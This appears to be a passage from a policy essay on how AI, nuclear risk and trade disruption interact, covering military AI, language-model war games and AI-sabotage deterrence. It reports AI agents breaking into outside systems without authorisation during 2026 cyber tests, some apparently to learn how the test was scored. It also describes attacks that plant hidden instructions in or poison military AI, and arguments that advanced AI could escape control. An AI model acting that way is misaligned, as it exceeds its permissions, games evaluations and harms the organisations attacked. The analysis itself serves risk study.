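Drezner also argues from history. A major war in Europe, a pandemic, high inflation and democracies turning inward describe the years around 1920 almost as well as the early 2020s, so perhaps history is only repeating itself. That is not very reassuring, because the earlier crises were linked. By Drezner's own account, the First World War helped to spread the influenza pandemic through troop movements and censorship, and the damage from both weakened the peace that followed. He adds that the world turned much darker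 a decade later.

Andreas Kluth, a Bloomberg columnist, argues in The Business Standard's *So we’re in a polycrisis. Is that even a thing?* that crises have always interlocked. He traces current connections from climate change to migration, from the pandemic to inflation, and from inflation and disinformation to populism. But he points out that many interacting causes also brought down the Western Roman Empire, and that scientists have long had names for such patterns, including feedback loops and tipping points. For Kluth, the new thing is that people have noticed how little they understand. He advises readers to pick a crisis they know something about and work on it.

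Kluth therefore agrees with the separate-risks view about what to do, but hardly about the facts. If past crises also made one another worse, then compounding is old, but it can still be a serious danger. His practical advice depends instead on whether a specialist can make progress on one crisis while the others continue.

### Buffers

A more substantial argument is that some forces counteract shocks. Drezner takes it from the economist Noah Smith, who thinks believers in the polycrisis underestimate these forces. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less and other producers make more. Central banks raise interest rates to curb inflation. Voters and governments turn against leaders who start wars or deny election results. A response to one problem may also help with another, as when European governments responded to the loss of Russian gas by building renewable energy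 faster.

The record since the pandemic offers some support. In 2021 the news was full of shortages of shipping containers and computer chips, but by early 2023, Drezner observes, the stories were about gluts of both. He also mentions research that has found little evidence for the older theory that scarce resources would lead to more international violence. As another sign of recovery, he wrote that populism had been trending downward for about a year, but in November 2024 American voters returned Donald Trump to the presidency.

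Of the three risks, this argument is most convincing for trade and least convincing for nuclear escalation, largely because of the time available to respond. Manufacturers who lose a supplier may need months or years to find another, and most can survive the wait. A president who receives a warning of incoming missiles may have minutes, and there is no equivalent of a rising price to discourage a mistaken launch. Nuclear relations do have buffers, such as submarines that can retaliate later, hotlines, and fear of the result, but people have to maintain them, and one of them, the New START treaty, has lapsed.

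Buffers can also shift harm to others. A country that stockpiles minerals after its supply is cut off protects itself but worsens the shortage for everyone else.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The main argument for calm about AI is that it will spread slowly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its economic effects will take decades to arrive. The word does not mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

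They distinguish four steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations rebuild their work around them. Quick progress in the first step does not make the others quick. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little at first because they put them into buildings laid out for steam. The large gains came decades later, when owners changed the layouts and organised workers differently. Hospitals, airlines and power companies adopt new software even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee their work.

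If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, several proposed links between the three risks are weaker. A rival's AI would not suddenly make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, so the country would have less reason to strike first or to cut off trade in a panic. Armed forces, market participants and regulators would have years to find out what goes wrong.

But Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. Military AI is the part of AI most directly connected to nuclear weapons. An army in wartime may also adopt a tool much faster than a hospital would.

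AI can be a normal technology and still be dangerous in a crisis. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the view of AI as a normal technology as one of three outlooks on its future. It lists the hazards that come with this outlook: uneven adoption, systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, more people gaining new abilities, and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Automation bias in an early-warning centre is one way AI could lead to nuclear war without any breakthrough in the technology.

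In the "mirage" view, one of the report's other two outlooks, AI is overhyped, and the dangers are fraud, premature use and wasted capital. AI could then be linked to the other risks through finance, if a collapse in AI investment damaged the wider economy. In the other outlook, "autonomous power", current systems are early versions of something that people may fail to control. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in May 2026 that AI was developing quickly but still performed unevenly. Rapid progress does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is mostly about adoption, but it does leave institutions less time to adapt.

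### When losing control would be fatal anyway

Some people treat the risks as separate because they think AI is far more dangerous than the other two. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much more capable than humanity, built with anything like present methods, would end up with aims of its own and kill everyone in pursuing them. If they are right, the state of world trade and the number of nuclear warheads would hardly matter, and food reserves and spare suppliers would not help because there would be no survivors to use them.

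This seems right about the severity of the harm, since a catastrophe that is already total cannot become worse by coinciding with another. But the other risks could still affect how likely the catastrophe is, as some invented figures illustrate.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds such a system, and a 95% chance that it kills everyone if they do. The overall risk is 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5%. If an arms race leaves developers less time for safety work and the 95% becomes 97%, the overall risk rises only to 48.5%. People who are this pessimistic about control can reasonably treat this increase as minor. But if the race also raises the chance that someone builds the system from 50% to 70%, the overall risk becomes 0.70 × 0.97 = 67.9%.

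Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of advanced AI. Rival governments would have to agree to it and check that the others complied, which would be harder during a trade war or a nuclear standoff. So even on their view, nuclear risk and trade disruption could matter a great deal before anyone builds such a system. Trade disruption might also lower the danger from AI if a severe chip shortage delayed its development.

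People who are not nearly certain that advanced AI will end in disaster have more reason to care about nuclear risk and trade disruption. If competent developers could make a powerful system safe given enough time, then anything that reduces that time is a serious problem.

### The reply to the critics

In *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood respond to the complaint that the polycrisis is only history happening. They claim that global risks are worsening at an accelerating rate and that the resulting crises coincide more often. Their main evidence is environmental. The planet's surface was about 0.75°C warmer than its 1880–1920 average in 2000 and about 1.2°C warmer in 2023, when they wrote. They cite warming of 0.18°C a decade between 1970 and 2010, and a predicted 0.27°C a decade from 2010 to 2040. Outbreaks of diseases that jump from animals to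 people have become more frequent and, on average, more severe. Because warming makes such outbreaks more likely, they expect extreme weather and pandemics to coincide more often.

They conclude that the past is a poor guide because humanity survived its many earlier bad periods under physical conditions that no longer hold. In Vox, Homer-Dixon adds that people use six times as much energy as in 1950, and that a disease can now circle the world in weeks, whereas cholera took years in the nineteenth century. He largely dismisses the hope that markets will absorb the shocks. He expects extreme weather to hit several of the world's main grain regions at once before long. Higher prices can move the remaining grain to whoever will pay for it, but they can't produce another harvest that year.

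This answer is strong on climate and disease because it includes a mechanism and measurements. It gives much less support to the claim that AI, nuclear weapons and trade form one system. None of the measurements concerns AI or nuclear arsenals, and the growth in energy use shows that the world has changed a lot, not that its dangers now cause one another. If the past really is a poor guide, people who expect the links to do harm can't rely on it either.

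The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Drezner accepts that crises can worsen one another and that governments should insure against the worst cases. Polycrisis researchers accept that one crisis may occasionally dampen another and that the mechanisms are poorly understood. The two sides still disagree about how often crises worsen or dampen one another, and general arguments about complexity cannot settle that question.

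### The questions that divide the three views

For AI, nuclear weapons and trade, the disagreement comes down to a handful of links. Each could raise danger, lower it or make little difference:

- Does AI in military systems make a mistaken or hasty nuclear launch more likely, or does better information help leaders avoid one?
- Does a race for advanced AI tempt the side that is behind to attack, or does it make both sides more careful?
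- Does cutting trade between rivals remove a restraint on war?
- Do export controls slow dangerous AI down, or do they push it into places that outsiders cannot see?
- How much of the world's trade, food supply and finance would fail after nuclear weapons were used?

People on the three sides expect different answers, and they also expect the answers to fit together differently.

| Question | Compounding view | Shared-cause view | Separate-risks view |
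|---|---|---|---|
| Do the links raise danger or lower it? | They mostly raise it | They do little once rivalry is held constant | The effects are mixed, and some lower it |
| How strong are they? | Strong enough to change the odds of catastrophe | Weak beside the effect of rivalry | Weak, because buffers absorb most shocks |
| Does a shock unrelated to rivalry spread to the other risks? | Often | Rarely | Sometimes, but it fades |
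| What happens if rivalry eases? | All three fall, unless the links keep them high | All three fall | Some fall, and each still needs its own remedy |
| Do the links close into a loop? | Yes | No, the effects run outward from rivalry | No, the chain breaks somewhere |

The last row depends on the ones above it, because a feedback loop exists only if every link in it is real. It also matters whether each link raises or lowers the next risk. If trade restrictions raised the chance of war, fear of war sped up the AI race, and the race led to more restrictions, the loop would reinforce itself. If fear of war instead made governments slow the race, with the other two effects unchanged, the loop would dampen each shock.

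## Whether military AI makes nuclear war more likely

The more likely nuclear dangers from military AI come from software with more limited roles than launching missiles on its own. Such software could mislead officers about an attack, reveal where a rival keeps its missiles, draw nuclear forces into a conventional war, or help someone deceive a government during a crisis. For any of these to end in nuclear war, several things would have to go wrong in turn, and armed forces have so far built only some of the equipment involved. Public discussion tends to start with a machine that launches a missile on its own. Perry World House observes that governments have found that idea easy to reject, although they have made no formal commitment against it.

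### Warning systems and advice to leaders

A nuclear warning system gathers signals from satellites and radars so that officers can judge whether an attack is under way. A decision-support system goes further by interpreting information or proposing options for a commander. The US Department of Defense's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would bring AI close to both kinds of system, aims to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI's main task in the strategy is to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort would bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same scheme.

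That is a plan to connect networks, which is different from having software advise a president on a launch. So far, armed forces have used AI for more ordinary work. The American system Project Maven picks out possible targets in drone imagery. In 2023 the Department of Defense was also testing five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on military planning, according to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

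A system of this sort could help cause a nuclear war only if its software first produced a wrong answer. The software might meet conditions that its training data did not cover, or an enemy might interfere with it. An enemy could feed false signals to sensors, corrupt the data a system learns from, or hide instructions in material it reads, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Developers' usual tests rarely reveal such weaknesses because they measure performance under fixed conditions, without an enemy trying to fool the software.

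Next, the officers on duty would have to believe the answer. Automation bias is worst when people have too little time, too much information and high stakes, as they would in a nuclear alert. Officers who have relied on software for years may also have lost the skill to judge the raw data themselves. But people who have seen a system fail may ignore it when it is right.

Some evidence on this step is reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But no experiment can reproduce the few minutes a president would have before missiles landed. Sceptical operators are also only a partial safeguard because,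 as the paper notes, the fault may lie with senior commanders who decide to adopt a flawed system. Commanders may have reason to do so if, as the Federation of American Scientists warns, their organisations measure success by how many AI systems they field and how quickly.

Finally, a leader would have to act before anyone found the mistake. AI could make this more or less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the optimists' argument that new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, leave less time to respond to a first strike, so faster and more accurate warning would steady a government. Pessimists answer that faster analysis leads people to expect faster decisions. If software saves five minutes, a government can use them to check the warning, or it can plan to launch five minutes sooner, and its choice depends more on its war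 plans than on the software.

### Better warning and independent checks

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false even in a good system. To use invented figures, suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. When this sensor gives an alarm, the chance that an attack is real is only about 9%. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 50%.

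A second sensor of the original quality would help far more, if its errors were independent of the first one's. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days, so a double alarm would be real about 99.99% of the time. This kind of cross-checking worked in November 1979, when a training exercise appeared on American warning computers as a large Soviet attack, and officers who checked directly with satellites and radars found no missiles.

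AI could weaken the second check while improving the first. Suppose that the same software interprets both sensors, and that half of its mistakes on one also appear on the other. A double alarm would then be real only about 16% of the time, but to the officers on duty it would look the same as one from independent sensors. The case for better warning is good, but it depends on keeping at least two sources of information that do not share software, training data or a supplier. An armed force that buys one AI system to combine all its data could easily lose that independence without noticing.

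### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that could destroy all its rival's weapons in a surprise attack would have much less to fear from a war, and the rival would know it. Governments protect some of their weapons by keeping them on the move, on trucks or in submarines. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that AI could make it much easier for intelligence services to locate warheads, missiles and submarines.

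*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses a proposal for how this might work on land. Satellites would pass over a country's roads every 24 minutes, drones watching from a distance would help fill the gaps, and software would follow each missile truck despite attempts to hide it. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 24 km between satellite passes, and a missile fired from another continent takes around half an hour to arrive. The attacker would therefore need to track the trucks almost continuously, and the drones would have to survive the defender's air defences.

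Some analysts expect networks of uncrewed aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles to threaten missile submarines. Satellites, drones and image-recognition software already exist, but a network that can track a country's whole mobile force and destroy it at once has only been proposed.

Destroying the whole force is much harder than destroying most of it. If an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of 20 missile trucks, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per truck, it would be about 82%. Assuming independence may understate the attacker's chances, because one breakthrough in tracking could expose every truck that uses the same kind of concealment.

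Having several kinds of nuclear force helps protect a country against such a breakthrough. The United States and Russia have land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so a way of finding missile trucks would leave most of their weapons safe. States with smaller arsenals that rely mainly on mobile land missiles are more vulnerable. Defenders can also use AI, for example to plan less predictable routes or make better decoys.

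The fear that nuclear weapons can be tracked could do harm even if the tracking would fail in practice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that once it becomes more feasible to destroy nuclear weapons before they are launched, every nuclear power has to assume that its own are at greater risk. No government can test a rival's tracking system except in a war. A cautious government might spread its weapons out early in a crisis, give more officers authority to fire them, plan to launch on warning, or build more warheads. The first three steps make an accidental or hasty launch more likely. More warheads might steady the defender but alarm the other side.

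### Conventional war that reaches nuclear forces

AI is already used in conventional war. The Federation of American Scientists cites press reports on Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza and on AI's role in the war in Iran. Neither Hamas nor Iran could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In a war between nuclear powers, militaries would use the same kind of software to choose among airfields, missile trucks and command posts, some of which would have both conventional and nuclear roles.

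A disaster could begin if an AI system recommended striking a missile truck that is a sensible conventional target but also carries nuclear warheads. Staff might have hundreds of recommendations to approve that day and not check whether the truck has a nuclear role. After the strike, the enemy would have to decide whether it was a mistake or the start of an attempt to destroy its whole nuclear arsenal. If its leaders believed the arsenal was under attack, they might use their remaining nuclear weapons before losing them.

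People can make the same mistake without software, as India's strikes on Pakistani bases with probable nuclear roles suggest. AI mainly adds volume and speed, which leave staff less time for each target. AI could also help by comparing every proposed target with a list of nuclear sites and holding any match for a senior officer to review. But intelligence services would have to compile the list correctly, which is difficult when a rival hides its nuclear weapons among conventional ones.

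Autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without further orders pose a more drastic danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that future arsenals of such weapons could knock out an enemy's command posts or nuclear weapons especially quickly. A nearer problem is the American plan to bring nuclear communications into the wider command network. If conventional and nuclear orders travel over the same links, an enemy that jams those links to win a conventional battle will also cut the president off from nuclear forces, even if it doesn't mean to.

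Nuclear planners take escalation from conventional war seriously. According to Perry World House, the American official Elbridge Colby spoke in August 2026 of "rationally employable, limited options" for managing it. Limited nuclear use would stay limited only if the other side recognised it as limited, which would be hard for a government whose sensors or communications had just failed.

### Forgeries and intrusions in a crisis

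Software for making realistic fake images, voices and videos is already widely available. In March 2022, early in Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video showed the Ukrainian president telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly denied it. In December 2016, in a case that didn't involve AI, Pakistan's defence minister reacted to a false news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too.

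Nothing came of the minister's mistake, and much more would have to go wrong for a forgery to start a nuclear war. It would have to reach a leader, survive checks by intelligence services that have their own sources, and provoke a military step to which the other side responded. A fake order to a missile crew would also have to get past the codes that authenticate real ones. A forgery is more likely to do damage indirectly, by angering the public and making it harder for leaders to back down, or by making them doubt a genuine message from the other side.

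Cyber intrusions are more worrying because the target often cannot tell whether an intruder plans to copy files or disable the system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that AI could improve cybersecurity but warns that an adversary could use it to undermine cyber defences and threaten command and control. During a standoff, a government that found an intruder in its warning network might fear that it would soon be unable to detect incoming missiles.

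In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separately found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Anadolu, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If an agent from one nuclear power entered another's military networks, its government might deny the intrusion for a similar period because it had neither ordered nor noticed it.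 The victim might reasonably disbelieve the denial, since a government that had ordered the attack could now make the same excuse. For war to follow, the agent would have to reach a sensitive network during an already dangerous crisis, and the victim would have to treat the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

### Language models in war games

Because there are hardly any real cases to study, researchers have had language models make decisions in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues ran an early and influential experiment with models from 2023. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (one neutral, one after an invasion and one after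 a cyberattack).

All five models escalated at first, sometimes in sudden jumps, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over a whole game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in around 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. The researchers called their work a proof of concept, and the models are now well out of date.

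That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a war game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then chose a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. The game offered no nuclear options.

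Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Not all the differences pointed towards war. In the first move the models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI weapon pick targets. Among teams that began with de-escalation, 65% of the human ones turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73% to 86% of the simulated ones. With so few human teams, that gap is only suggestive. Oddly, describing all the simulated players as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the teams did.

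In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a simulated nuclear crisis. In each game, models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

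At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of all-out strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

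All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because of random accidents in the game that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear-level moves only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

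### From a model's play to a state's conduct

Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a big enough lead won outright. Some of the nuclear use was therefore good play. Payne replies that different models behaved very differently under the same conditions, and two copies of GPT-5.2 did play each other for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The rules therefore did not dictate every result, but all the models still had an incentive to escalate. Players also had no reason to consider what would happen after the last turn, whereas a real leader has to consider living in what remains of the country.

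GPT-5.2 escalated much less in a different test. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and seven other models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. They varied the countries and wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, though nuclear threats and use together made up between 8% and 23%, depending on the model.

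Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games instead of single decisions. If each of two players had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, at least one of them would do so in about 47% of games of average length. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the rules, the deadlines and the way moves in a long game build on earlier ones. The two designs give very different estimates of how inclined GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

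The models' answers vary even within one study design. When the models in the benchmark were asked the same crisis question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. For 24%, they recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. Language also affects the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision about a nuclear strike and varied only the language. Some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. The strike carried no risk of retaliation, and Touchent presented it as a move in an academic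 game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching.

The war games are weak evidence about whether a state would go to war, and would be even if their results were perfectly stable. A government decides through officials who disagree, consult allies and fear for their own families, while the simulated advisers in the Taiwan game hardly argued at all. No nuclear power proposes to let a language model make the decision, either.

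These results are better evidence about what software might recommend to a careless adviser. An official who asked a model once and got a proposal for a nuclear threat might not know that asking the same question again would have produced a proposal for talks. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal. Their benchmark did not test whether officials would take the advice. An experiment that gave experienced officials the same nuclear crisis, with and without AI advice, would provide much more direct evidence about the chance of war.

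### Keeping the decision in human hands

Governments have taken some steps to keep AI out of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having now said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea. The Biden–Xi statement matters because the two rivals agreed on little else about nuclear weapons, and because officials can cite it if a future military programme gives AI too large a role.

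The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is only a statement, with no provision for inspections. The nuclear powers could not keep a reference to human control in the final drafts at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. The promise also leaves governments free to use AI in early-warning systems. A human in full control would still have to judge whether a warning was real, as Petrov did in 1983 when a satellite system reported an attack.

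States may also be tempted to give up some control deliberately. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that could help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, as summarized by Payne, suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because those systems reduce human control. A state that fears a surprise attack could find this attractive, even though automation would make a false alarm more dangerous.

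Perry World House is fairly hopeful that governments can agree on more. It argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly because they have to fit it into training, doctrine and routine, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will still be changing for years. This slowness also suggests that AI has not yet changed the chance of nuclear war much. AI could later raise or lower that chance, and much will depend on procurement and planning decisions, such as whether a second warning system runs on the same software as the first.

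## Whether the race for advanced AI invites attack or restraint

A government might go to war over AI that nobody has built yet. If its leaders expect a rival's AI to leave their country defenceless within a few years, they may launch a preventive attack while they still can. The same fear might instead produce restraint if each government expects its rivals to wreck any attempt at a runaway lead.

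The feared outcome is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every other state. It might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at every kind of mental work, or from superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Its promises of peace would not reassure a rival, because nobody could enforce them once it had the advantage.

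### When attacking looks cheaper than waiting

This example uses invented numbers to show how a government might decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme. The government believes that the rival has a 40% chance of gaining a decisive lead, which would do the government 50 units of harm. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.40 × 50 = 20. Attacking would itself do the government 5 units of harm and bring a 10% chance of a war that would do 200, for an expected loss of 5 + 0.10 × 200 = 25. Waiting has the lower expected loss, so the government holds back. But if it puts the chance of war at 5%, the expected loss from attacking falls to 5 + 0.05 × 200 = 15, and the government attacks.

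The choice between attack and restraint changes at a 7.5% chance of war. No intelligence service can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance, so the decision may depend on which adviser sounds more confident.

These sums assume that an attack removes the whole danger. In practice the rival could rebuild, so it matters what share of the danger the attack removes. The government attacks if

share removed × chance of rival's success × cost of that success > cost of attack + chance of war × cost of war

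Changing one or two beliefs at a time gives these results:

| What the government believes | Cost of waiting | Cost of attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 | 25 | Wait |
| The chance of war is 5% | 20 | 15 | Attack |
| The rival's chance of success is 60% | 30 | 25 | Attack |
| The rival's success would cost 80 | 32 | 25 | Attack |
| The chance of war is 5%, but war would cost 1,000 | 20 | 55 | Wait |
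| The chance of war is 5%, but an attack removes only half the danger | 20 | 25 | Wait |

Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive, which favours waiting over attacking. But leaders who think a rival's AI could find and disable their nuclear forces will expect to lose much more if the rival succeeds, and that favours attack.

Fear of being attacked makes waiting look even worse. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a spiral in which each side thinks the other will strike if it believes a breakthrough is near, so each has a reason to strike first. Suppose the government in the original example also sees a 20% chance of a rival attack on its own AI programme, which would cause a loss of 30. That adds 6 to the expected loss from waiting, raising it to 26. The government now attacks even though it still puts the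 chance of war at 10%, and its rival can make the same calculation.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI sees a dilemma in their work. If AI makes war more likely mainly when leaders believe in its power, experts who brief leaders on how much AI could change the world may add to the danger. But keeping leaders ignorant is also risky, because they might learn the same thing suddenly during a crisis.

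### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this regime rivals would disable an AI project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

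The proposal describes increasingly severe steps. A government starts with espionage to find out how far a rival has got. If it discovers a threatening project, it can turn to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Each step delays the project and warns the rival that worse may follow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres built in remote places so that a strike would not kill civilians.

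Threats of sabotage can deter governments only if governments can see one another's progress, agree at least roughly on what would justify sabotage, and believe the threats. Hendrycks and Khoja think present conditions favour deterrence. Developing the most advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

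Their main threshold is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They single it out because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It would also leave people with little oversight of what the systems were building, so even the developer's allies would have reason to worry.

The threat of sabotage lowers a state's expected gain from racing. Suppose an AI programme costs 10 and has a 40% chance of a success worth 50. The expected gain is 20 − 10 = 10, so the programme looks worthwhile. If rivals have a 70% chance of stopping it, its chance of success falls to 12% and the expected gain becomes 6 − 10 = −4, so a sensible government would not begin.

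Once it has spent the 10, however, it can still expect 6 from carrying on and nothing from stopping. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have raised a similar objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote: giving up a programme would leave a state about as badly off as having the programme sabotaged, so the threat may not persuade it to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would help even then, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Still, the threat works much better on a government that has not yet started than on one close to finishing.

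### Thresholds, visibility and credible threats

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas progress in AI can be hard to recognise. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. They ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on its own is a clear enough line, and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Both replies have some force, but a company that automates its research one task at a time may cross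 the line without any outsider noticing when. Estimates of how much time a rival would have also differ. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks AI systems designing their successors could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

Arnold focuses on how well governments can see a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are far harder to detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The model had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. A government that relies on hardware counts can also overestimate a threat. In Arnold's scenario, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington mistakes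 this for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotages it.

More spying would not necessarily solve the problem. A spy who learns how far a rival has progressed can often also steal the method, so each side has good reason to treat the other's monitoring as theft. Each also has reason to hide its progress or spread false reports about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They favour inspections and ways of verifying where AI chips are. This answers only part of the objection, because although governments would misjudge one another anyway, one that has prepared sabotage in advance can act on a mistake much faster.

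Credibility is probably the hardest condition to meet. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear war over a data centre. The sabotage might also fail, or its victim might rebuild elsewhere. Most governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous.

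Hendrycks and Khoja expect that last attitude to change as officials grasp what is at stake. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They cite America's vague nuclear threat to show that vague threats work, but Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat to argue that sabotage would be reckless. If the threat protects the power grid, it may protect American data centres too, which would deter the sabotage their scheme relies on.

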